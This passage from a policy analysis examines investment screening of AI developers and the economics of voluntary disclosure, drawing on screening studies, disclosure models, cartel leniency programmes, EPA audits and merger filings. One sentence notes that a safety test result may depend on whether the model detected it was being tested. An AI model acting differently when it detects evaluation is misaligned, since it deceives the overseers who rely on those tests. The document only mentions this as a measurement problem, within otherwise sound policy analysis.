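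The European evidence points more directly to uncertainty. *Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) studies cross-border venture deals in Europe from 2007 to 2022. It compares screened sectors, before and after screening began, with unscreened sectors in the same country and with the same sectors in countries that did not yet screen them. This should remove the effect of a national recession or a worldwide boom in one technology.

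Eichenauer and colleagues estimate that without screening, investors would have made about 2,000 more deals in the screened sectors, in addition to the 7,200 they made. That is a loss of about 22% (2,000 ÷ 9,200). The effect was stronger for later funding rounds and for investors from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments had blocked very few deals, so they attribute most of the loss to uncertainty and the cost of going through a review.

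A venture investor has to think about the eventual sale as well as the purchase. If foreign buyers may need approval in eight years, under rules that nobody can predict, the start-up is worth less today. Officials can also read the rules very broadly. Austria, for example, screened a Japanese company's purchase of Playbrush, a Viennese start-up that makes electronic toothbrushes for children.

But Eichenauer and colleagues cannot separate the harmless deals that investors dropped because of uncertainty from the dangerous ones that governments wanted to deter. Some of the 2,000 missing deals may therefore be ones that screening was meant to stop. The study also doesn't show how many would have gone ahead if governments had kept screening but published clearer grounds.

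Studies of whole-company purchases find a similar decline. Using much the same method, Eichenauer and Wang (2024), in *Mild Deglobalization*, estimate that screening reduced cross-border acquisitions by at least 11.7%. Godsell, Lel and Miller, in *U.S. National Security and De-Globalization*, find that foreign takeovers in security-related industries fell mainly among American companies that did a lot of research.

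*Selective Scrutiny* presents discretion more favourably. After the 2018 law, Chinese companies bought far fewer American technology companies, while purchases by companies from close allies changed little. If officials can use a broad power against a few investors without deterring the rest, the power discourages less investment than the European results suggest. However, the fall in Chinese purchases may have other causes, including the trade war and China's limits on acquisitions abroad.

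Legal 500's *FDI Scrutiny* (2026) reports a law firm's survey of 811 dealmakers, in which 53% had planned for longer timetables or higher costs because of tighter security screening. Law firms sell advice on this problem and so have a reason to overstate it, but the figure is believable given how long British and American reviews take.

Despite these drawbacks, screening does seem to slow the spread of technology. Before 2018, American and Chinese biotechnology start-ups that shared a Chinese investor tended to make progress at the same time. Afterwards the link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind. Paine and colleagues also describe Kateeva, an American maker of machines for printing displays, which raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors in 2016, when American money was scarce. Its engineers later left, and its know-how appeared to move to China. A strict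 review might have prevented that, or it might just have left Kateeva without the money.

Nobody has put a reliable value on this security benefit. Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues, whose model Paine and colleagues discuss, found that higher barriers to foreign corporate investors could be worthwhile if the security cost of leaked technology equals 2.3% of national income. If the cost is more modest, lower barriers are better in the same model. In a review, von Zedlitz found good evidence that screening deters investment, but none that settles how much it improves security.

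None of these studies examines AI developers separately. The largest developers are probably harmed less than the average company in the studies, because they can raise tens of billions of dollars from American cloud companies. A small AI start-up with few domestic investors is more vulnerable.

### Do governments favour domestic buyers?

A vague security test could let governments protect domestic companies from foreign competition. Dinc and Erel (*Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions*, 2013) studied how EU governments reacted to large merger attempts between 1997 and 2006. They found that governments widely preferred domestic owners to foreign ones, especially where the government was weak and far-right parties were strong. Open opposition to one bid in a country also discouraged foreign companies from making other bids there. The data end before most European countries had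 modern screening laws, so the study is better evidence of what politicians want than of how they use today's powers.

In a 2014 study cited by Eichenauer and colleagues, Connell and Huang examined five foreign acquisitions that the US government had blocked. The share prices of American competitors rose about 2% more than expected from the wider market's movements. Five cases are very few, and the rise does not establish a protectionist motive, because competitors may well gain even when the government blocks a foreign buyer for good security reasons.

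In the UK, buyers with British links accounted for 52% of call-ins in 2025–26 and five of the nine final orders, figures that don't suggest a simple preference for domestic buyers. But a fair comparison would need the number of harmless and risky deals each group proposed, and the nationality figures don't show that.

Paine and colleagues point out that companies may lobby to have their industry classed as essential to national security so that they face fewer foreign rivals. Outsiders struggle to tell when this has happened because officials keep much of the evidence secret.

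The Japanese company Nippon Steel ran into this problem after it agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023. The steelworkers' union opposed the deal. In March 2024, an election year and well before CFIUS finished its review, President Biden said US Steel should remain in American hands. CFIUS failed to agree on a recommendation, and Biden blocked the purchase on security grounds in January 2025. The companies sued, alleging that he had decided in advance to win the union's support and that the review was a sham. The White House replied that security and trade experts had found a risk to national security.

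Biden's early statement gives the allegation some force, and the disagreement within CFIUS makes the reply less convincing, but neither proves that he did not believe the risk was real. Steel matters to armed forces, and CFIUS's published factors include domestic production for defence.

President Trump then reversed the decision in 2025, after a second review. In return, the government received a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as closing plants and moving jobs abroad. A&O Shearman sees this as a sign of a more transactional approach. The law and its published factors had not changed between the two decisions. The reversal was not purely political, because the terms had improved, but a lawyer who knew only the statute could not have predicted the ban or the conditions for lifting it.

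### What courts will check

American courts give investors some procedural protection. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, close to airspace that the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. In Ralls v. CFIUS, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government had denied the company due process because officials had not shown it the unclassified evidence behind the decision or given it a chance to respond to that evidence.

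Congress has barred courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal, but the judges held that they could still examine how the government had reached that decision. Ralls had no right to see classified evidence, however, and the court did not consider whether the wind farms were dangerous. The case was settled in 2015, and Ralls sold the projects. The ruling gave later investors a useful right, but it will help them least when the important evidence is secret.

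British judges can review a minister's order, but so far they have been similarly cautious. The government ordered the investment firm LetterOne to sell the broadband company Upp because of LetterOne's Russian owners. LetterOne challenged the order, but the High Court ruled against it in 2024 and gave the minister wide latitude in judging the security risk. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court likewise gave substantial weight to the government's security judgement when it upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. That law came from Congress rather than CFIUS, so the case is only indirect evidence of how judges would treat a decision on a single investment.

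Judges' caution is reasonable up to a point, because they have no intelligence service and a wrong guess about a foreign investor could be dangerous. But their caution leaves companies with little protection if officials follow the correct procedure while acting for a political reason. The lawsuit over US Steel might have shown whether a court would look into a president's motives, but the companies had no need to continue once Trump approved the deal, so the courts never decided the question.

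## How predictability should affect disclosure in theory

A developer waiting for approval of an investment may discover a problem with its model, such as that it helps novices break into company networks. In most deal reviews, officials won't ask about this. The developer can tell them or keep quiet. It can also choose not to run tests that might reveal such problems. Economists have studied these choices for decades, mostly between sellers and customers, and their work suggests that predictable decisions can make disclosure either more or less likely.

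### Why silence can look like the worst news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling apples in boxes that hold up to 100. Customers know the seller has counted the apples. If the label gives no number, they can conclude the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by saying so. If the label promises at least six, they can conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague.

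Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in what he called a persuasion game, and mentioned a regulated firm and its regulator as possible players. The regulator does best by adopting "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm then does best by disclosing everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose five developers have tested their models for some danger and scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, where 100 is the most dangerous. Officials impose stricter conditions on a developer the higher they think its score is. If everyone stays silent, officials assume the average of 50, so the developers with 0 and 25 do better by revealing their scores. The remaining three average 75, so the developer with 50 reveals its score too. The last two average 87.5, so the developer with 75 does the same, and officials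 then know that the silent one scored 100.

This works only under assumptions that AI deals fit badly. Disclosure must cost nothing, officials must be able to check what a company tells them, and the company may be vague but cannot lie. Officials must also know that the company has the information, and the company must know which findings officials will welcome.

To encourage disclosure, officials must also be able to count a developer's silence against it. A competition authority generally can't hold a missing safety test result against a deal, so a developer loses nothing by staying silent. Officials with open-ended discretion can treat silence as suspicious. Published criteria could have the same effect if they required officials to treat a missing result as the worst possible one.

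A safety result can be difficult to check because it may depend on how hard the testers tried and on whether the model detected that it was being tested. For claims that cannot practically be checked, Grossman suggested warranties, since a seller who refuses to guarantee a product gives buyers reason to doubt it. California's promise not to object to OpenAI's plan works a little like a warranty because it depends on OpenAI's candour.

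Disclosure can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model helps attackers may help other attackers. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely but details only with trusted technical bodies. A confidential report to officials would avoid much of the danger, though the developer might still worry about leaks.

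Officials may not have time to read everything either. In another version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only some of the seller's data, so the seller reports the most favourable part. An official who can study ten of a developer's 200 test results should therefore expect to receive the ten best, and assume that the other 190 are no better than the worst of those. Choosing which ten to see would help the official.

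### Doubt about what the developer knows

Unravelling can stop early if officials aren't sure that a developer has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this doubt to explain why managers keep some information from investors. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple case in which a seller's test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a good result announces it, while one with a bad result says nothing and looks the same as a seller whose test was inconclusive.

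Suppose 100 developers seek approval and 75 of them have run a test on which higher scores are worse. Their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and officials can't tell who has run the test. The 25 developers with scores above about 67 will withhold them. Those scores average about 83, and the 25 developers that never ran the test would average 50, so officials estimate a score of about 67 for every developer that reports nothing. That is lower than the true score of any developer that withheld its score. If 96 developers had run the test, only the 16 with scores above about 83 would withhold them.

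Officials can therefore learn more by finding out which tests a developer has run. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. With a dated list of a developer's tests, even without the results, officials could infer much more from its silence about any one of them.

### Doubt about how officials will react

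Under open-ended discretion, the developer also may not know whether officials will count a finding for or against an investment. Suppose its model is exceptionally good at detecting software flaws. One official might block a foreign investor to protect that ability, while another might approve the investment quickly so that the country's own defenders can use the model sooner.

Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, studied firms that are unsure what their audience wants. As they explain in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post of the same name, this uncertainty alone does not stop unravelling, because a firm can still work out how an average audience would respond and disclose if that response is favourable enough. For some firms to stay silent, firms must also dislike risk. Silence gets them a middling response from any audience, while disclosure might bring a very good or a very bad one.

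In this model, firms disclose moderate information and withhold extreme information. If developers behave the same way, officials will hear about the ordinary findings and miss the ones they most need. Bond and Zeng also found that firms disclose less as they become more averse to risk. This effect could be large for a start-up that depends on one investment.

### The price of owning up

Unravelling depends on what officials infer from silence, but a developer may also disclose because it fears being found out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who can report their own harmful acts. An authority examines people with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s* on those it catches. Anyone who reports before being examined pays a fixed amount *r* instead. A person who cares only about average costs will report if *r* is no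 more than *p* × *s*.

The authority can set the penalty for those who report, *r*, equal to the chance of being caught times the penalty if caught, *p* × *s*, or very slightly below it. People then have almost the same reason as before to avoid harm, but the authority no longer has to investigate those who report. If 20 of 100 companies have something to report and do so, and officials examine 30% of the rest, they carry out 24 examinations instead of 30. Reporting also replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one, which helps anyone who dislikes risk. Competition authorities use similar reasoning in their leniency programmes for cartel members.

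The same comparison can show how published criteria and discretion affect a developer's choice. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has a safety finding that nobody else knows about. If it stays silent, officials have a 0.3 probability of discovering the finding later, in which case the developer would lose 50. The expected loss from silence is therefore 0.3 × 50 = 15.

Suppose published criteria attach a condition to the finding, such as extra security for the model's files, and meeting it costs the developer 10. The developer will disclose because 10 is less than 15.

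Now suppose officials have open-ended discretion, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance they will block the deal, which would cost it 100. Disclosure again costs 10 on average, so a risk-neutral developer (one that cares only about averages) will still disclose.

A risk-averse developer may not disclose, because it could lose 100 by disclosing but at most 50 by staying silent. If it weighs each loss by its square, losing 100 is four times as bad as losing 50. The expected weighted loss is then 0.1 × 100² = 1,000 for disclosure and 0.3 × 50² = 750 for silence, so the developer stays silent. The published condition would have a weighted loss of only 10² = 100. A developer that is only slightly risk-averse would still disclose, but a start-up that would run out of money without the deal probably wouldn't.

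The developer's estimate of the chance of a block matters as much as its attitude to risk. Even a risk-neutral developer stays silent if it puts that chance above 15%. At 20%, for example, it would lose 20 on average by disclosing. Officials may block only one such deal in ten, but a developer that has seen few decisions could easily guess wrong. Officials could reduce this problem without giving up any discretion by publishing anonymised figures on how they treated findings that developers volunteered.

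### When published criteria discourage disclosure

The result reverses if a severe finding always blocks the deal under the published criteria. The developer would then lose 100 for certain by disclosing the finding, so it hides it. It would have disclosed the same finding under discretion, where the chance of a block was 10%.

| How officials treat the finding | Average cost of disclosure | Average cost of silence | What a risk-neutral developer does |
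|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria require a condition | 10 | 15 | Discloses |
| Discretion, with a 10% chance of a block | 10 | 15 | Discloses |
| Discretion, with a 20% chance of a block | 20 | 15 | Stays silent |
| Published criteria require a block | 100 | 15 | Stays silent |

To change the last result, the government would have to raise a developer's expected loss from hiding the finding. If the chance of discovery stays at 0.3, the total loss when officials catch the developer has to exceed 100 ÷ 0.3, or about 333, which is nearly seven times the original 50.

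Predictability therefore encourages developers to disclose findings that will pass and can lead them to hide findings that will fail. Suppose ten developers have one finding each, nine of them minor and one severe. If the criteria impose the condition for minor findings and a block for severe ones, officials will hear about the nine and miss the tenth. With discretion, they will hear about all ten if developers expect a 10% chance of a block, but none if developers expect 20%. Officials might well rather know about the severe finding than the other nine, but discretion won't reliably lead the developer to disclose it.

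The reversal also assumes that officials with discretion would be lenient. If developers expect officials to block nine in ten severe cases, they will hide severe findings under either method. And some findings ought to block a deal, such as evidence that an investor could easily copy a model capable of attacking power stations. A government can't soften the consequences of such a finding just to encourage developers to disclose it.

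Discretion could also encourage disclosure by making developers afraid of stricter rules. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (2018) models firms that disclose more when regulators threaten to require it. In the model, firms mostly disclose just enough to prevent the new rules, and often some firms disclose while others benefit. A vague threat might therefore persuade one or two developers to publish something reassuring, but it is a poor way to get all of them to disclose their worst findings.

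### Choosing not to look

A developer that expects a bad test result to hurt it can choose not to run the test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared requiring firms to disclose what they know about their products' dangers with letting them withhold it. If what firms know is held fixed, mandatory disclosure is better for customers. But firms learn more when they may withhold bad results, so a duty to disclose can defeat its own purpose.

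To extend the example, suppose a test costs 3 and has a 20% chance of a severe result and an 80% chance of a clean one. A clean result speeds up approval, which is worth 10 to the developer, so testing brings an average gain of 8 before the cost of the test. Suppose also that officials cannot punish a developer for failing to disclose something it never looked for.

| Treatment of a severe result | Gain from clean results | Cost of the test | Average cost of severe results | Total | What the developer does |
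|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A condition costing 10 | 8 | 3 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | +3 | Tests and discloses |
| A certain block, with the original penalty for concealment | 8 | 3 | 0.2 × 15 = 3 | +2 | Tests and hides a severe result |
| A certain block, with a penalty above 333 | 8 | 3 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | −15 | Does not test |

The large penalty gets a developer that already has the result to disclose it, but it leads an uninformed developer not to look. Officials are then no better off, and the developer loses its chance to fix the problem. *The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds the same trade-off in its model. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also reduces the search for information, so the best fine may be below the maximum.

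Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favourable to compulsory disclosure. He found that sellers who are allowed to hide bad results have too much incentive to investigate, and concluded that making them disclose is socially desirable. Too much testing seems a minor worry in AI, because a test usually costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, and many of the people it would protect are not parties to the deal.

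His result also depends on the seller and buyer knowing equally little at the start, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. In their example, someone who has lived in a house for ten years suspects that there is water under the foundations. If the law requires sellers to disclose what a surveyor finds, those with the strongest suspicions may decide not to hire one, so that buyers will assume their houses are average. Similarly, an AI developer's engineers may have seen a model do something worrying in ordinary use, and its managers may then put off the formal test until the deal has closed.

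A right to stay silent would preserve developers' incentive to test, but officials could easily undermine that right. Bar-Gill and Porat note that the right is worthless if a buyer may ask whether the seller investigated and got bad news, and the seller must answer truthfully. Officials with open-ended discretion can ask a developer about anything, and a developer that expects to be asked about a test has less reason to run it.

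Polinsky and Shavell found that the disclosure rule makes no difference when firms must always compensate customers for any harm, because customers then don't need to know the risk and firms take it into account when they set their prices. This result is little help with advanced AI, because a serious accident could hurt people who never bought anything from the developer and cost far more than the developer could pay.

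### Protection, testing and penalties

A government that wants to hear bad news should start by limiting what a developer can lose by reporting it promptly. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested safe harbours, which protect companies from liability for what they disclose. In a deal review, published criteria could promise that a finding reported within, say, 15 days would lead at most to conditions or a pause while the developer fixed the problem. In the example, the developer's loss from those consequences would have to be no more than 15.

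The deadline matters because a developer that could still claim protection once investigators began asking questions could wait and report only in the 30% of cases where discovery was close. If the protected cost was 10, it would then expect to pay 3 instead of 10. The protection also should not be too generous, because a developer that pays less than 15 has less reason than before to avoid building a dangerous model.

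A promise like this has to bind the officials who decide the deal. If they have open discretion, the developer has only their word that they won't use its own report against it. A reserve power creates the same problem on a smaller scale. The government could keep the power but, when a developer reports a finding promptly, limit it to imposing conditions below a published ceiling. If no condition can fix the danger, the government has to choose between blocking this deal and encouraging the next developer to come forward, unless it can learn about the danger in some other way.

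Required testing offers such a way. Developers can no longer choose not to look, and because officials know that every developer has a result, one that stays silent can't pass for one that hasn't tested. Required testing also needs much smaller fines, because anyone can see that a report is missing. In the last row of the table above, testing leaves the developer 15 worse off, so a fine of slightly more than 15 would be enough if it were certain to follow a skipped test. An independent tester that sent the results to officials and the developer at the same time would also remove the chance to hide them.

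But the government has to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the brake cables would last. A list of AI tests will have gaps like these, and developers could run the listed tests with little effort and avoid the rest. Prompt disclosure therefore still needs protection for everything the list leaves out.

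Penalties for concealment work best as support for the other two measures. A company can't pay more than it has, as Kaplow and Shavell stress. If the chance of discovery is 0.3, a start-up worth 200 faces an expected penalty of at most 0.3 × 200 = 60, too little to make it reveal a finding when disclosure will certainly cost it 100. Better detection reduces the penalty required. Raising the chance of discovery to 0.6 would lower it from about 333 to about 167.

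The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives it. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must compensate buyers if they later find that the seller withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Higher damages or a greater chance of detection make the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers will pay more to a silent seller if they expect compensation for any bad news. Investors in an AI developer might reason the same way, so a fine for hiding a safety finding should go to the government rather than to them.

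## What other regulators learned about voluntary disclosure

Cartels provide the longest test of whether companies confess more readily when they know what will happen to them. A cartel is a group of companies that secretly fix prices or share out customers. From 1978 to 1993, the US Justice Department decided case by case whether to prosecute a member that confessed. It then began to guarantee immunity to the first company in each cartel to meet published conditions.

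### American leniency before and after 1993

The US Justice Department announced its original leniency policy in April 1978 at a meeting of in-house lawyers, who laughed nervously when they realised the speaker was serious, according to Competition Policy International's *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* (2019). A company could ask for leniency if it confessed before an investigation began, but prosecutors could still refuse. The department received roughly one application a year, according to *Status Report* (Hammond 2002), an official account of the programme.

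In 1993, the Department of Justice changed its leniency program to make immunity automatic for a qualifying company that confessed before an investigation began. It extended that immunity to the company's directors and staff if they cooperated, and allowed prosecutors to grant immunity even after an investigation had begun. Prosecutors have no discretion to refuse a company that meets the conditions for automatic immunity, according to the department's *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through an Effective Leniency Program*. Applications rose to more than one a month after the changes.

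The Department of Justice's *Key Aspects of Revised U.S. Antitrust Division Corporate Leniency Program* gives the six conditions. The department must not have heard about the offence from anyone else. The company must have stopped taking part promptly after discovering it, and must confess fully and keep cooperating. The confession has to come from the company rather than from a few individuals, and the company should repay its victims where possible. It must not have forced others to join or clearly led the cartel. Officials still have to judge what counts as prompt or who led, so the guarantee is firm only for companies that plainly qualify.

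Only one company per cartel can get immunity, so members race to confess first. Hammond reports that companies sometimes approached the department less than one business day after another member had secured first place. In a cartel of graphite electrode makers, the first to confess paid no criminal fine, the second paid $32.5 million and the third paid $110 million. A fourth company pleaded guilty and paid $135 million. Fines also depend on a company's sales, so the order of confession explains only part of these differences.

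The department damaged confidence in its promise in 2004, when it withdrew conditional immunity from the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen, alleging that the company had stayed in a cartel after discovering it. The department later brought charges. A federal judge dismissed them in 2007 after finding that Stolt-Nielsen had kept its side of the agreement, but it had taken the company three years of litigation to get what the department had promised.

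The Department of Justice now publishes its *Leniency Policy* together with answers to common questions and model agreements. Since 2022 it has required companies to report an offence promptly after discovering it, so they can no longer wait to see whether investigators are getting close.

### What caused the increase?

Applications rose more than twelvefold, but nobody can say how much of the rise came from certainty, because the department also made its offer more generous. Companies already under investigation became eligible. Executives who might have gone to prison could now protect themselves by having their company confess, and they often had to approve the confession.

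Penalties were rising too. Congress increased the maximum fine for a company from $1 million to $10 million in 1990, and new sentencing guidelines in 1991 tied fines to the sales that a cartel affected. By 1999 the drug company Roche was paying $500 million for its part in a vitamin cartel. *Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines* (Connor and Miller, 2018) studied companies fined between 1996 and early 2010 for taking part in international cartels. It found that fines closely followed the economic harm, so a company could roughly estimate the fine it risked by not reporting its cartel.

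More enforcement may also have produced more confessions. In 2002 the department had about 30 grand juries investigating suspected international cartels, and more than half of those investigations began with evidence from a case in an unrelated industry. A company negotiating over one cartel could get immunity for confessing to a second and a bigger discount on its first fine, so each successful investigation gave the next group of companies more reason to come forward.

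The best-known attempt to measure the policy's effect is *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009), which used all the federal charges against cartels over 20 years. (This is Nathan Miller, not Connor's co-author.) Nobody can count the cartels that officials never find, so Miller looked at how discoveries changed over time. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump at first. If it also deters companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level.

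Miller found this pattern and estimated that the detection rate rose by about 60% and the formation rate fell by about 60%. Suppose there are 100 secret cartels before the reform, and each year officials find 10% of them and ten new ones form. After the reform, officials find 16% a year and four new cartels form. Discoveries rise from ten to 16 in the first year, drop below ten after about five years and eventually settle at four. An official who looked only at the final figure might think the programme had failed.

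Higher fines alone would probably not have produced the initial jump, since they don't make an existing cartel easier to find. Extra investigators or any other improvement in detection around 1993 could have produced it. Competition Policy International says that lawyers were sceptical of the 1993 policy and that it took some time to become effective. Companies may have waited to see the department keep its promise, or they may have responded mainly to the huge fines of the late 1990s.

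Laboratory experiments suggest that the race to confess helps deter cartels. With leniency available, a high fine deterred people from forming cartels even when the authority had no chance of discovering them by itself, apparently because they feared that a partner would confess. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more.

### Europe's two notices

The EU made a similar change nine years later. Under the European Commission's 1996 notice, the first company to reveal a cartel could expect a reduction of 75% to 100% in its fine, but learned the exact figure only when the case ended, often years later. In its 2002 notice, the Commission promised full immunity to the first company that supplied enough evidence for a surprise inspection, and confirmed the immunity in writing near the start of the case. About 80 companies applied in the nearly six years of the first notice, and more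 than 160 in the first four years of the second.

These counts include companies that wanted only a reduced fine, and several applicants could belong to the same cartel. The Commission had also just imposed its largest fines up to that point, on vitamin makers in 2001. Steffen Brenner studied EU cartel cases from 1990 to 2003 and found no evidence that the 1996 notice made collusion harder. That contrasts with Miller's result for the more certain American programme, but Brenner's data end too soon to test the 2002 notice.

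The American and European experiences both suggest that certainty encourages voluntary disclosure when staying silent is already dangerous. They are much weaker evidence that certainty would work without that danger.

### Environmental violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers leniency for a wider range of offences, most of which don't involve a partner who might confess first. Its Audit Policy, which began in 1995, can reduce the penalty for a company that finds a violation, reports it promptly (currently within 21 days) and fixes it. The EPA waives the whole punitive part of the penalty if the company found the violation through regular checks, and 75% of it otherwise. It also gives a loose assurance that it won't recommend criminal prosecution.

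*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had shipped hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or failed to install pollution controls, while others had mislabelled materials or missed a report. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent danger.

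*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) combined data on which facilities used the EPA's self-disclosure policy with data on inspections and enforcement. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or if the EPA had warned their industry of closer scrutiny. The agency told small steel mills, for example, that they had a "unique opportunity" to comply before inspections increased. Facilities also disclosed more often where they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Both published protection and fear of discovery seemed to encourage disclosure, although inspectors may also have chosen plants that had more violations to report.

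*Corporate self-policing and the environment* reached a different conclusion about inspections. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation over two years with 551 whose violations the authorities had discovered, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. But officials often discover violations by inspecting, so the comparison group probably included unusually many inspected companies, which would make it hard to see whether inspections also encourage disclosure. The studies agree more closely on what companies disclosed. The companies that came forward in this study were more likely to disclose reporting failures than illegal emissions or permit breaches.

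Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) suggest in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that companies do not report significant violations because the EPA's terms are a bad deal for them. A company has to look for problems before it can report them, but investigating can make the regulator more likely to discover them, for instance because a disgruntled employee learns what the investigation found. Disclosure models similarly predict that companies will report findings with minor consequences for them and hide, or avoid looking for, those that could have serious ones. The EPA's exclusion of violations involving serious harm strengthens the pattern but doesn't fully explain it, since many emissions violations do qualify.

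The EPA had carefully avoided promising companies fewer inspections in return for disclosure. But Toffel and Short compared facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that those that disclosed were inspected less afterwards, especially if they had good records. They also had fewer later violations. A revised version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), found these benefits among facilities with clean records but not among those with poor ones. Disclosing may not have improved anything, since well-run plants may be more willing to disclose, but regulators still learned something useful about plants that already had a good record.

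Some companies that voluntarily disclose violations also promise to monitor themselves in future. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with poor records were significantly less likely to keep that promise, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Regular surveillance made companies more likely to keep it than explicit threats did. An AI agency that relied on voluntary reports would therefore still need to check developers itself, particularly any that had concealed problems before.

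### Protecting the person who reports

In American aviation, the government protects the individual who reports a safety problem. Since the 1970s, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report dangerous incidents to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, ran the scheme at first but handed it to NASA within a year because pilots were reluctant to confess to their own regulator. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, even if the FAA hears about it from someone else. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

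The scheme has collected well over a million reports, but that total doesn't show how many accidents it prevented or how many people would have reported without protection. A 2004 government audit that Toffel and Short cite found no formal national programme to measure the scheme's effectiveness. The scheme is a good model for separating the body that receives safety reports from the one that punishes people, but it doesn't prove that this separation works.

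The evidence is better on workers who report their employers. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examines press releases about companies that had broken workplace-safety rules. After a release, tips from employees rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry, and by more where the law protected employees more strongly. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. Protecting engineers who report a hidden test result could similarly make discovery more likely, and so give their employer more reason to report first.

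### Documents that merging companies must hand over

Merger review is closer to an AI developer's situation because the company wants approval for a deal, but officials rely mainly on compulsion. A company that must report a deal in the United States has to include Item 4 documents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Record DOJ Penalty for Alleged “Systemic” HSR Violation* describes these as internal papers about the deal that discuss subjects such as markets, market shares, competition and expected savings.

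If a cloud company's board reads a presentation arguing that buying a developer would keep the developer's best model away from rivals, the company has to submit the presentation. It would not normally have to submit test results showing that the same model helps people make weapons, unless they appeared in a document that analysed the deal's effect on competition.

If the filing raises concerns, officials can issue a "second request", a lengthy and expensive demand for more documents and data. In July 2026 the Justice Department revived a faster option, in which companies first produce a smaller set of priority documents and a senior executive certifies under oath that the set is complete. Officials must then offer a meeting within 21 days and decide what to do next within another 14, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Healthcare Quarterly Update Q3 2026* (2026). Companies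 therefore know when they will get an answer, but they must still comply with the full request if officials remain unsatisfied.

Merger law bars the agencies from making these filings public, except in court or administrative proceedings, and exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. It also bars the agencies from sharing them with state governments without the companies' consent. Washington and Colorado therefore require certain companies to send copies directly to their attorneys general, according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster*. Those companies may now have to trust state offices, as well as the federal agencies, to keep their filings confidential.

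Foreign investors face similar rules when they file with CFIUS. A full notice covers the investor's owners and government ties, and includes the American company's cybersecurity plan. CFIUS must keep the information confidential, but may share it with Congress and, for security purposes, with allied governments. It can fine companies up to $5 million for a material misstatement or omission. Members of its Known Investor Program would supply much of the information about themselves in advance. Officials might learn from an AI developer's cybersecurity plan how easily someone could steal a model, but not what the model can do.

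### Omissions and false answers

Compulsory disclosure doesn't stop companies from leaving things out. In August 2026 the private equity firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million to settle Justice Department allegations about 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. The department alleged that KKR had altered documents in filings for eight deals, omitted required documents in ten and failed to file at all for two, with some deals counted more than once, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). KKR denied the claims.

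The department originally sought more than $650 million. It said that in at least two deals the missing or altered documents hid possible plans to buy up many companies in the same business, according to Nixon Peabody's *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues KKR for Serial Violations of Federal Premerger Review Law* states that in many cases KKR identified the omitted documents only after officials began investigating. Officials reviewing each deal separately had apparently noticed nothing wrong. If the allegations are right, signed certifications were not enough without an occasional audit.

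A European case is more relevant to AI because it concerned what a company's technology could do. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link them. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined Facebook €110 million but left its approval of the $19 billion deal in place. An AI developer might make a similar statement about what its model can't do, and officials would need technical staff or an independent tester to check it.

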